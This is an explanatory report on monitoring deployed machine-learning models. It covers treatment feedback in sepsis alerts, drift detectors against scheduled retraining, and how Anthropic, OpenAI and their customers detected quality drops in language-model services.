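In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) produced the same effect by simulating extra treatment in the data for a published hospital model. Its measured AUROC fell substantially, although its predictions had not changed. They also prove that the rate of bad outcomes among patients without an alert is unaffected, provided the model influences care only through its alerts. In the example, this rate is 100 in 9,000, or 1.1%, in every row. If the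 model had really deteriorated and flagged only 120 of the 400 patients heading for shock, the rate would be 280 in 9,000, or 3.1%. Monitoring missed cases can therefore reveal some real failures, but not an increase in unnecessary alerts.

Retraining on these records can do harm. In the last row, the flagged patients have a 12% rate of shock, so a retrained model may learn that such patients are at fairly low risk and stop flagging them. If doctors then stop treating them early, their risk goes back up to 30%.

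Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if the records showed organ damage and a suspected infection, which they identified from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. If an alert prompts a doctor to place those orders for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the records may show a sepsis case and a correct alert. The researchers think a large distortion is unlikely because sepsis rates did not rise when the four health systems introduced the new version, and all four had already used the old one for alerts.

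In the worst case, a model's prediction causes the predicted outcome. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers an artificial lung only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model gives certain transplant patients a 9% chance, so the hospital withholds the treatment and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on these deaths, the predicted chance falls to zero. The model now looks more accurate, and the hospital never learns whether the treatment would have saved anyone.

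### Monitoring only untreated patients

One remedy is to check the model only on patients who did not receive the extra treatment. If doctors treat a random 900 of the 1,000 flagged patients, about 30 of the remaining 100 will go into shock, which is the correct rate. But doctors are more likely to leave a patient untreated if the patient looks well, so the rate among untreated patients might be only 15%.

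*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that a monitor can still work if this bias stays constant, because a change in the model's reliability will change the rate among untreated patients. The paper adapts the CUSUM procedure to compare predicted and actual risk among patients with similar scores. But if doctors get better at spotting who can safely go untreated, the rate may fall from 15% to 8% and set off an alarm even though the model is as good as before.

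This method doesn't withhold care from any patient, but it detects drift more slowly as doctors trust the model more, because fewer patients go untreated. If 100 patients go untreated in a given period instead of 1,000, collecting the same number of outcomes takes ten times as long. Patients at hospitals that rely heavily on a model may therefore be exposed to its mistakes the longest.

### Estimating what treatment prevented

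Ansari and colleagues try to correct the records by estimating how many cases the alerts prevented. Their formula for the share of alerts that would have been correct without the model's influence is

corrected share = observed share − (effect of the model on the overall rate / share of patients flagged)

In the last row of the table, the model flags 10% of patients and lowers the overall rate of shock by 1.8 percentage points, from 4% to 2.2%. The corrected share is 12% + 18% = 30%, as it should be.

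The hospital can't observe the 4% directly, so it has to estimate how well the treatment works and how much more often doctors use it because of the model. If it estimates that treatment prevents 40% of cases instead of 60%, the corrected share is 20%. If it estimates 70%, the share is 40%. Estimating the effect from ordinary records requires accounting for everything that influences both treatment and outcome, and no test can confirm that the hospital has done so.

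This method doesn't withhold care either, but a wrong estimate could lead a hospital to keep a bad model or abandon a good one. It also allows only one prediction per patient or hospital stay, whereas Epic's model updates its score every 15 minutes.

### Withholding some alerts at random

The most reliable remedy is to hide the model's output for a random group of patients, called a hold-out set. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) suggests this as a way to retrain a model safely and notes that it also works like a clinical trial of the model. However, patients in the hold-out set lose any benefit from the alerts.

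In the example, hiding the output for 5% of patients would affect 500 people, about 50 of whom would have been flagged. Without early treatment, 15 of those 50 would go into shock, compared with six if doctors treated them all early, so hiding the output would lead to about nine additional cases of shock. The hospital could then estimate the share of correct alerts, but the standard error would be 6.5 percentage points, too large to reveal a moderate decline.

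In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024), Chislett, Aslett and colleagues discuss who should bear this burden. Asking for consent respects patients' choices, but volunteers may differ from other patients and so bias the results. Choosing whole hospitals at random lets each doctor treat all patients alike, but makes care depend on where people live. Chislett and colleagues favour random hold-out sets in general, because an inaccurate model harms everyone, but they accept that the risk to patients may sometimes be too great even with consent.

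The cost per person can fall as the population grows. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proves that the total cost of keeping a model up to date in this way can grow as slowly as the population to the power of two thirds. At that rate, a population 1,000 times larger would have 100 times the total cost, or a tenth of the cost per person.

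The figure of nine additional cases also depends on the assumption that the alerts help. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the evidence that sepsis alerts save lives does not come from randomised trials. In one well-known study, patients whose care teams confirmed an alert within three hours had an 18.7% lower death rate than those whose teams did not, but the faster teams may have had more staff, or patients who were more obviously ill. Hiding some alerts for a limited time is much easier to defend when their benefit is this uncertain than it would be with strong evidence that they save lives. It would also help to settle whether they do.

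*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes the view that monitoring should minimise patients' exposure to a faulty model. A hospital that takes this view might choose a rough measure that reacts quickly over an unbiased estimate that takes a year.

### Can one hospital monitor its own models?

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should stop relying on occasional manual checks. They cite a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had plans for monitoring after deployment. They propose formal tests with known error rates, first for a change in the data and then for a fall in performance greater than a tolerance chosen in advance. Michigan's experience supports their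 criticism, since the hospital paused its alerts only after nurses reported a problem.

The difficulty is getting enough labels, which Dolin and colleagues acknowledge is an open problem. Suppose a model normally catches 60% of sepsis cases and this falls to 50%. The hospital needs about 150 sepsis cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a single test at the 5% significance level. If it tolerates a fall of up to five percentage points and tests only for a larger one, it needs about 610.

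In Wong, Currey and colleagues' data, Michigan had about 11 sepsis cases a day, so it could collect 150 in two weeks and 610 in eight weeks. Two small rural hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 102 cases between them in five and a half months. At that rate, each would need 16 months to collect 150 cases and five and a half years to collect 610. By then, the model, the patients and the treatments would probably all have changed.

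Expert labeling also takes a lot of time. If 4% of patients have sepsis, doctors would have to review about 3,750 randomly chosen records to find 150 cases. At ten minutes each, that would take over 600 hours. Software can label the records much faster, but the results depend on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same scores and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. A hospital that changed its definition could easily mistake the resulting change in AUROC for drift.

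When an outcome takes a long time to observe, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests checking an earlier one, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. This shortens the wait but doesn't solve the problem of small numbers, and treatment can alter the earlier outcome too.

The Paragon Health Institute, an American health-policy group, proposes testing devices periodically, at longer and longer intervals if their results stay stable. It would reserve continuous performance monitoring for devices whose outputs are inherently unpredictable. This would save work, but a model that had been stable for years could have gone wrong in March 2020 just after passing a test.

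A formal test is worth requiring where there are enough cases to give it reasonable power. Small hospitals would have to pool their results with others that use the same model, but a good average can hide poor performance at one site, as the differences between Wong, Currey and colleagues' four health systems show. In the meantime, even a small hospital can count its alerts. The two rural hospitals each saw about 33 patients a day. If the share with an alert rose from 9% to 21%, as it did in the spring of 2020, staff would be able to see the increase within a week. They could then review the records of recently flagged patients and decide whether to keep the alerts on.

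## Eleven data streams: drift detectors against scheduled retraining

A team could retrain its model on a schedule, such as every week, without checking for drift. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) compared this approach with drift detection on 11 data streams. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, usually predicted better with scheduled retraining than simpler models did with a drift detector. The paper also argues that drift detection is ill-posed, because the way a detector divides its data determines what drift it reports, and because nobody knows when drift happened in most real streams.

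### How random alarms can raise accuracy

Researchers often test a new detector by attaching it to a classifier that starts again from scratch after every alarm, and they credit the detector if accuracy rises. Albert Bifet, one of the inventors of ADWIN, criticised this practice in *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017), which showed that resetting the classifier without checking for change can also improve accuracy. According to *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2017), Bifet found that these resets gave the highest accuracy on two popular datasets, Electricity and Forest Covertype.

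The Electricity data cover two years in New South Wales, and the task is to predict every half hour whether the price will rise or fall. Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, pointed out that repeating the last label is right 85% of the time. If the labels were independent, it would be right only 51% of the time. Runs of the same label last almost three and a half hours on average.

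Žliobaitė then considered a classifier that ignores the inputs and predicts whichever label has been more common since its last restart. If it never restarts, it always predicts a fall and is right 58% of the time. If it restarts after every record, it repeats the last label and is right 85% of the time. Between these extremes, its accuracy rises with the number of random alarms that restart it. Žliobaitė also collected 17 published results for adaptive classifiers on this dataset, and 11 of them were worse than repeating the last label.

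Other benchmarks have the same problem. In the original Poker Hand data, repeating the last label is right 43% of the time, as expected by chance. In a version distributed with a popular software package, it is right 75% of the time, and *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) could not establish why. *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) reports that repeating the last label is right about 90% of the time on a dataset with 40 classes.

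*Learning from Data Streams* (2022) distinguishes drift, where data points are not identically distributed, from runs of identical labels, where they are not independent. If each label has an 85% chance of repeating the previous one, and the process never changes, the stream has runs but no drift. Frequent restarts would still help a simple classifier on such a stream.

### Where to split a window

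Gower-Winter and colleagues illustrate their first argument with a stream of random numbers whose mean rises steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps and whose standard deviation stays at 1. A detector splits the stream at some point and compares everything before the split with everything after it. The table shows what the detector would find for three possible splits, given enough data.

| Split at step | Mean before | Standard deviation before | Mean after | Standard deviation after |
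|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| 90 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 1.0 |
| True values at the two ends | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

An early split describes the start of the stream well but the end badly, and a late split does the reverse. A split in the middle, which is common in practice, describes both badly. About 8% of the values in each half fall on the other half's side of 5, whereas the true distributions at the two ends hardly overlap. Even ADWIN, which tries many splits, averages over a gradual change.

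The choice of where to split the data matters most if the team retrains on the newer window. With a split in the middle, the new model learns from data with a mean of 7.5, although the current mean is 10.

However, the two means in this example differ by 5 wherever the split falls, and Gower-Winter and colleagues accept that a detector might well raise an alarm. If a stream's data points are independent and its distribution never changes, a split can't create drift, because both windows have the same distribution. A split can appear to create drift when the data follow a cycle. In the earlier example of foreign payments, comparing Friday with Saturday shows a large change but comparing two whole weeks shows none, so the team has to decide which comparison it needs.

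### Alarms that nobody can check

The second argument is that in most real streams nobody knows exactly when drift occurred, so nobody can check a detector's yes-or-no answers. Of the 11 real-world streams that Lukats and colleagues used, only one came with the exact time of every drift. This is less of a problem in some deployed systems. A hospital knows roughly when COVID-19 arrived, and software logs can show when a data feed broke. But such records cover only the changes that someone noticed or thought to log.

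Researchers therefore judge detectors by the classifier's accuracy instead, which Gower-Winter and colleagues consider a logical error. If a detector finds harmful drift, restarting the classifier may improve its accuracy, but an improvement doesn't prove that the detector found drift. The detector may have restarted the classifier often enough to exploit runs of identical labels. A detector can also correctly detect drift without improving accuracy, because the drift was harmless or the restarted classifier had too little data to learn from.

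A restart also lets the model learn from new data and makes it forget old data. Learning from new data is nearly always useful, but forgetting helps only if the old data have become misleading. Scheduled retraining can add new data without discarding the old.

### Forests retrained on a schedule

Gower-Winter and colleagues' experiment used 11 data streams of 1,600 to 581,012 records each, including electricity prices, weather and insect measurements. The researchers tested two detectors that monitor a model's errors, DDM and ADWIN, and two that monitor its inputs, D3 and IBDD. They paired each detector with two simple learners: naive Bayes, which treats features as independent within each class, and Hoeffding trees, which are decision trees that grow as data arrive. They tested two versions of D3, making ten pairs. After each alarm, the learner started again from scratch.

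They compared these pairs with the same learners reset at fixed intervals, usually every 60 records, and with several kinds of forest. Two online forests, the adaptive random forest and the Mondrian forest, updated after every label. Only the adaptive random forest has built-in drift detectors, and it replaces trees that stop working. They also retrained ordinary random forests every 50, 500 or 5,000 records, depending on the stream, using either all the data so far or only the latest batch. The table gives each method's median accuracy rank among the 22 tested.

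| Method | Drift detector? | Median rank |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive random forest | Built in | 2 |
| Mondrian forest | No | 3 |
| Random forest, retrained on all data so far | No | 3 |
| Random forest, retrained on latest batch | No | 4 |
| Ten pairs of a simple learner and a detector | Yes | 9 to 16 |
| Naive Bayes, reset on a schedule | No | 12 |
| Hoeffding tree, reset on a schedule | No | 13 |
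| Hoeffding tree, never reset | No | 13 |
| Random forest, trained once on 100 records | No | 14 |
| Naive Bayes, never reset | No | 17 |

Some form of updating clearly helped. On one stream with ten classes, the forest trained once was right 14% of the time, compared with 81% for the one retrained on all data. (Part of that difference arises because 100 records are few for ten classes.)

The gap between the forests and the detector pairs is weaker evidence against detectors, because the forests are better learners. Comparisons within one learner are fairer and slightly favour detectors. All five Hoeffding trees with a detector ranked between 9 and 12, ahead of the tree with scheduled resets. This is plausible, because 60 records are very few for growing a tree. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* (2018) explains that a lasting change makes the existing tree less relevant or even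 invalid, so the usual remedy is to detect the change and reset all or part of the tree. For naive Bayes, two of the five detector versions beat scheduled resets.

The online forests had an advantage in the first comparison because they learned from each label immediately, while the ordinary forests learned only at the next scheduled retraining. Gower-Winter and colleagues therefore ran the online forests again, updating them only on the ordinary forests' schedule. The table shows the adaptive random forest's accuracy on five of the streams.

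| Stream | Adaptive forest, updated at once | Adaptive forest, on the schedule | Better of the two scheduled random forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 88.3% | 81.1% | 81.9% (latest batch) |
| Forest Covertype | 89.4% | 69.7% | 78.7% (all data) |
| Insects, abrupt drift | 71.4% | 66.7% | 69.8% (latest batch) |
| Weather | 78.1% | 77.2% | 79.1% (all data) |
| Rialto bridge images | 72.8% | 63.3% | 81.3% (all data) |

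An ordinary forest beat both online forests on only four of the 11 streams in the first comparison, but on all 11 in the second. The adaptive forest's accuracy fell most on Forest Covertype. Repeating the last label is right 91% of the time on that stream, so much of the adaptive forest's original success there probably came from runs of identical labels.

The ordinary forest that kept all its data was the best of the four on eight streams, and the one that used only the latest batch was best on three. *Real vs. Virtual Drift* (Hinder, Brinkrolf and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why old data are so useful. The researchers trained models on 400 records, then added 200 from a different period. On three real-world streams with their natural drift, the additional data improved performance more often than not, because the benefit of a larger training set outweighed the harm from outdated records.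 On synthetic streams with real drift, the additional data usually made performance worse. Testing only on synthetic streams would therefore overestimate the value of discarding old data. Old data may help less when a model already has plenty of recent data.

Gower-Winter and colleagues did not test a random forest that retrains only when a separate detector raises an alarm. Comparing that forest with one retrained on a schedule would be the most useful test for a team choosing between the two approaches, especially if it counted how often each forest retrained.

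### Testing detectors on known drift

If accuracy is a poor guide, the alternative is to test detectors on streams where the times of the changes are known. Lukats and colleagues did this for seven detectors that use no labels, on their one stream with known drift times, which had five abrupt changes. They used a score called the mean time ratio:

(average gap between false alarms / average detection delay) × (1 − share of drifts missed)

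The table gives this score for three detectors, each with its best settings. The last column is based on settings the researchers chose for accuracy instead. It shows the number of streams, out of 11, on which each detector led to the highest accuracy, including ties.

| Detector | Records between false alarms | Delay in records | Drifts missed | Mean time ratio | Streams with highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
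| D3 | 20,664 | 92 | 60% | 105 | 2 |
| BNDM | 4,927 | 146 | 0% | 34 | 2 |
| IBDD | 2,451 | 211 | 40% | 7 | 5 |

(D3's ratio is an average over several runs, so it doesn't match the formula exactly.)

IBDD came first on accuracy and second to last on the ratio. It can raise another alarm immediately after a reset, so it resets the classifier more often than the other detectors can. But the ratio has faults too. It ranks D3 first, although D3 missed three of the five changes and BNDM missed none. It is also undefined for a detector with fewer than two false alarms, so a perfect detector would get no score.

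Another score, lift-per-drift, divides the gain in accuracy by the number of alarms. It was meant to stop detectors from benefiting from constant resets, but Lukats and colleagues found that it favours detectors that raise very few alarms. On seven of the 11 streams, settings with higher accuracy tended to have lower lift-per-drift.

*How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* replaces real detectors with random alarms on synthetic streams. Higher accuracy went with fewer missed drifts but also more false alarms. On two of the seven kinds of stream, accuracy barely changed when drift occurred, so it gave almost no information about whether an alarm came at the right time.

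In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026), Cerqueira, Gomes, Bifet and colleagues create known drift in real data. They shuffle a dataset to remove any existing drift, then introduce one change at a random time, such as relabeling one class as another or rearranging the features. An alarm counts as correct only if it comes within a set period after the change. They run 50 trials for each combination of dataset and type of change, and choose each detector's settings using other datasets.

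SEED and STEPD, which monitor errors, did well most consistently among the 14 detectors. A detector that monitors only inputs ranked first on every dataset when features were abruptly swapped, but was among the worst when labels changed, consistent with the proof about label-free monitoring. These tests measure detection directly, unlike accuracy. But shuffling also removes the weekly cycles and clustered errors that cause many false alarms in practice, and the detectors that monitor errors received every label immediately. False alarms are therefore likely to be more frequent, and delays longer, in deployment than these results suggest.

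### What scheduled retraining costs

In Gower-Winter and colleagues' experiment, labels and computing time were free. The Rialto stream contains 82,250 records, and retraining on all past data after every 50 records means about 1,640 retrainings, which process some 68 million records in total, counting repeats. This is manageable for a small forest but could be far too expensive for a large neural network.

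Labels can cost even more. Suppose each retraining of the fraud filter needs 10,000 newly labelled payments. A weekly schedule would use 520,000 labels a year. If fraud changes three times a year, a team that checks 100 random payments a day and retrains only after an alarm would use about 66,500. But the team would respond more slowly, since the CUSUM in the earlier example took about eight days to detect a harmful change at 100 labels a day. The saving also depends on checking only a sample of payments. Pham and colleagues note that retraining after alarms from a conventional error monitor can cost as much as retraining on a schedule, because such a monitor needs labels for all the data.

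Some teams can't retrain their models. A hospital that buys a sepsis model from a vendor may have to wait months or years for a new version, but it can turn off the alerts or warn its doctors the same day if it knows that something has changed.

Scheduled retraining also uses whatever data have arrived, including faulty records such as the amounts in cents in the earlier example. Testing the new model on other recent records may not reveal the mistake, because those records are faulty too, and the new model may well score better on them than the old one. If the team keeps all past data for training, the faulty records will affect every later model until someone removes them. Sepsis records altered by treatment can do similar harm.

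### When people need the alarm itself

A model that adapts quickly can hide a change from the people who need to know about it. In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) ran a CUSUM on the errors of an adaptive random forest. At the highest of three thresholds, the CUSUM needed about 50 more errors than normal to raise an alarm, which would have taken about 156 predictions if the error rate had jumped by 33 percentage points and stayed there. But the forest corrected itself sooner, and the CUSUM raised no alarm in any of 100 runs.

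At a middle threshold, the CUSUM missed all changes smaller than about 11 points, only 8% of 33-point changes, and 96% of 50-point changes. It missed the largest changes because the forest adapted to them fastest. Most of its alarms for smaller changes came after the forest had started replacing trees. At a low threshold, it caught nearly all changes above 15 points but raised too many false alarms on noisy data.

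This is good for a team that cares only about accuracy, but it could mean a missed leak for the operator of the water network mentioned earlier. One remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the model and monitor its errors, which the live model's learning cannot remove. Another is to use a different detector. When ADWIN checked the errors after every prediction, it missed fewer than 5% of the large changes.

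If people need the alarm itself, its timing and reliability matter more than the accuracy of a retrained model. *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* therefore evaluates detectors by how late they report drift and how many false alarms they raise.

Gower-Winter and colleagues think the current purpose of drift detection is misplaced, and that researchers should try to learn where and how data change, as well as when. That information would help a team decide whether to retrain the model, repair a data feed or leave the model alone.

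### When a schedule is enough

Scheduled retraining is a sensible default if correct labels arrive quickly, retraining takes little compute, and the model can't do much damage between retrainings. Electricity prices meet these conditions, because the market supplies each label within half an hour. A team in this position should still compare its model with simple rules, such as repeating the last label, and test whether keeping old data helps.

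The retraining interval should depend on how much harm errors cause. If the toy filter's error rate jumps from 3.8% to 7.4% at a million payments a day, it makes 36,000 additional errors daily. With monthly retraining, the next update would come about 15 days later on average, after 540,000 additional errors. Daily retraining would reduce this to about 18,000, but only if the labels were already available. If labels arrive a month late, a model retrained daily would still be learning last month's rule.

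Scheduled retraining is not enough if labels are scarce, the model is slow to replace, its predictions affect its own labels, or someone has to respond to the drift itself. Even when it is enough, the team needs automatic checks for missing and impossible values before each retraining, and must be able to restore an earlier version of the model.

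## Language-model services: lost quality at Anthropic and OpenAI, and changes tracked from outside

In most of the cases so far, the model stayed the same while the world around it changed. A company that runs a language model as a service, such as Anthropic with Claude or OpenAI with ChatGPT, also keeps changing the system. It may update the model, the instructions that precede every conversation, the software that picks each word or the hardware it runs on. Its customers may also bring longer documents and harder programming tasks. If answers get worse, either kind of change could be the cause, and the complaints look much the same.

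A change to the served system can raise the error rate just as harmful drift does, and detecting it is the same statistical problem. It is not drift in the sense used here, because the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers may stay the same.

Language-model answers also have no single correct label to check against, unlike payments, which are either fraudulent or genuine. A request to tidy up a program has many acceptable answers, and users disagree about whether a quick answer is better than a careful one. Providers therefore rely on indirect measures of quality, such as benchmark scores, complaints and the number of users who come back.

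Servers record failed requests as failures, so outright failures are much easier to notice than bad answers, which are recorded as successes. On 16 June 2026, the error rate for requests to several Claude models reached about 10%. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), the errors began at 17:23 UTC, and the company announced an investigation six minutes later.

### Three overlapping bugs in Claude

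In August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the cause was three separate bugs in the systems that run the model.

From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. The share began to rise on 29 August and peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic fixed the error on 4 September. The routing was "sticky", so once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one request misrouted.

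The other two bugs began in late August. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* describes one as a wrong setting that corrupted the output of two Opus models for about three days and of Sonnet 4 for about eight. The other was in a compiler, which translates programs into instructions for a chip. It disrupted the step that finds the most probable next words and affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

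The compiler bug was particularly hard to diagnose. Anthropic found that the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on which operations ran before and after, and even on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The company eventually replaced the approximate method for finding the most probable words with an exact one, which was slightly less efficient.

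Early complaints were hard to tell from the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic began investigating only in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent. The bugs were also hard to diagnose because they overlapped and each produced different symptoms on different hardware. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reported two resolved issues and a continuing investigation, and eight days later the company described three issues.

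Anthropic's benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups had all missed the problem. The company said its evaluations failed partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so the final answer may still be right. The software developer Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, points out that the company also limits engineers' access to conversations to protect privacy, especially conversations users have not reported. The engineers therefore could not simply read through recent answers to look for faults.

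### How a small share of bad requests disappears in the average

Suppose that 5% of answers are normally bad, and that the figure rises to 50% for the 0.8% of requests that go to the wrong servers. (These failure rates are invented, because Anthropic did not publish any.) The overall rate is then

0.992 × 5% + 0.008 × 50% = 5.36%

Each graded answer supplies about 0.00013 nats of evidence for such a small rise. With an average of one million answers between false alarms, Lorden's formula gives a detection delay of about 100,000 graded answers. The formula is conservative, but even a CUSUM designed for exactly this rise would need about 30,000, which would take 2,500 hours to grade at five minutes each. Another model could do the grading, but if it misjudged one answer in ten, the delay from Lorden's formula would increase to about 400,000 answers.

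| Share of graded requests affected | Rate of bad answers | Graded answers needed, by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 5.36% | 100,000 |
| 16% | 12.2% | 350 |
| 100% | 50% | 17 |

The fault is equally severe in every row, but it became about 300 times easier to detect when the affected share grew twentyfold, from 0.8% to 16%. A team that knew which requests to watch could have found it on the first day with 17 graded answers.

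Nobody knows that in advance, but a provider can run a separate detector for each group of servers, like the detectors for separate countries in the section on error rates. If there were 125 equal groups and one went wrong, its detector would need 17 answers from that group, which would take a random sample of about 2,100 answers from the whole service. As with the countries, this works only if the grouping separates the bad requests from the rest.

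Dilution also explains why a benchmark can miss such a fault. If 1,000 benchmark questions were routed like other requests, about eight would reach a wrong server, causing 3.6 additional failures on average. That increase is hard to detect in a single run because the total number of failures varies by about seven from run to run by chance. A benchmark run on separate servers would not reveal the fault.

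Individual users can have much stronger evidence of a fault than the company's averages provide. With sticky routing, a user's next 20 requests might all go to the wrong server and produce ten bad answers. If the normal rate of bad answers is 5%, the probability of getting at least ten is about one in 90 million. But the user can't easily rule out that the task had become harder, and the company receives the complaint among many others unrelated to the bug.

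### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

Users of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, also complained of lost quality in the autumn of 2025, around the launch of a new model on 15 September. OpenAI's usual product statistics and its staff's own experience showed no obvious problem. In late October, a team at the company spent a week proposing possible causes and testing them one by one. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported on 31 October that the team had found several small problems and gradual changes in how people used the tool, but no single large cause.

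One problem was a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence, which affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Another was some older hardware that gave slightly worse results. To find it, the team trained models that used details of requests, such as the software version, time of day and hardware, to predict whether users would keep using Codex. The team then ran benchmarks on each type of hardware, which gave some support for the hardware finding and helped to rule out patterns that had arisen by chance.

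The team also found that more sessions were using compaction, in which Codex replaces a conversation that has become too long for the model with a summary and continues from there. OpenAI's tests confirmed that performance falls as the number of compactions in a session grows. Overall quality can therefore fall as more sessions use compaction, even though the model and software are the same, just as the toy filter's error rose when odd payments became more common. A benchmark of short tasks would not show this decline.

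OpenAI improved the command users run to report problems, so that engineers could trace a complaint to the hardware that had handled the conversation. They were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. All staff also switched to the same version of Codex as customers, and the team removed over 60 optional settings that could have made one user's system behave differently from another's.

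The search did not find everything. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch, an outside developer, describes a fault that entered Codex on 1 October 2025 and remained until Fitch reported it on 8 January 2026. A security measure removed certain settings whenever Codex ran another program on the user's computer. Without those settings, some programs could not find their fast mathematical libraries and used slow ones instead, with no error message. In Fitch's test, a calculation that should have taken 0.24 seconds took 2.7 seconds. OpenAI merged a fix the day after Fitch's report.

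The diagnosis is probably sound, since Fitch reproduces release notes in which OpenAI gives thanks for the investigation. The importance of the fault is less certain. Fitch wrote the account partly for recruiters and does not say how many people were affected. Fitch says OpenAI had investigated for weeks, but Tibo describes a much shorter effort. The fault also slowed users' programs without changing the model.

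The Codex case does show how a thorough search can miss a fault. Tibo's team had tested every version of the Codex software from 0.40 onwards, including 0.43, which introduced the fault. But the fault appeared only on computers with particular library set-ups, which the test machines may not have had. Tibo also reports that users complained of slow tasks although OpenAI's measurements showed no general slowdown. Measurements of OpenAI's servers would not include time lost on a customer's computer, so this fault could explain a few of those complaints.

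### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic had a similar problem in the spring of 2026, this time caused by deliberate changes. Its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three of these changes.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Some users had been waiting so long for answers that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable, and a message in the program explained the change. Users still complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April. The company had detected the loss of quality in its tests but misjudged how much users would mind.

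On 26 March, Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume a session after a break of more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning again at every later step, so Claude continued working without the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Code reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it from the engineers trying to reproduce it, who took over a week to find the cause.

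Anthropic believes that the bug also made the system reprocess text it would normally have kept in temporary storage, which used up customers' allowances faster than expected. This reprocessing may have been an easier clue to detect, because a provider can count it on every request without grading any answers. A sudden increase after long breaks would not have proved that quality had fallen, but it would have shown engineers where to look.

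The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction to write at most 25 words between actions and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. Anthropic had tested the instruction for weeks and found no harm. The company then ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models, and removed the instruction on 20 April.

Detecting a drop of that size takes a large test. If a score falls from 80% to 77%, two independent runs need about 2,300 tasks each to have an 80% chance of showing the difference at the 5% significance level. Running the same tasks with and without the instruction usually reduces that number, because some of the variation between tasks cancels out. When many tests are run, one may show a drop by chance, but that is less likely here because both models' scores dropped.

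The table shows how long the faults with known dates lasted.

| Fault | Period | Days | Requests or users affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | 30 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Codex: missing settings | 1 October 2025 to 9 January 2026 | 100 | Users with certain library set-ups |
| Claude Code: lower effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | 34 | Users who kept the default |
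| Claude Code: lost reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | 15 | Sessions idle for over an hour |
| Claude Code: word limits | 16 to 20 April 2026 | 4 | Users of three models |

The three changes to Claude Code affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, when only the first change was in place.

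The company has since promised broader tests for every change to its instructions, and gradual releases for changes that might reduce quality. A gradual release makes detection easier if the company chooses at random who gets the new version. The two groups then have the same mix of tasks, so any difference between their results must come from the change or from chance. If 5% of the old version's answers are bad and 6% of the new version's are, grading about 6,400 answers from each group gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Rare faults still have little effect on the new group's overall results, and overlapping experiments can hide them.

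### Sending the same prompt every hour

Customers have fewer records than the provider, but they can control what they ask. If a customer sends the same prompt every hour, a lasting change in the distribution of answers must come from the service, and the customer can detect it without knowing the correct answer.

Random variation remains, because a language model usually draws each token (a word or piece of a word) from a probability distribution. Some services also report the logarithms of the highest probabilities in that distribution. These log-probabilities contain much more information than the token alone.

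Suppose a token's probability rises from 50% to 51%. By Lorden's formula, a customer who sees only the tokens would need about 69,000 answers to detect the change with a test that raises a false alarm once per million answers on average. The same change raises the token's log-probability by about 0.02. If repeated readings of the log-probability typically vary by 0.02, a customer who can see it would need about 28 readings at the same false-alarm rate.

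Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a monitor on this principle. (An API is the interface through which a customer's software sends requests.) It works as follows:

1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output, along with the log-probabilities of the most probable tokens.
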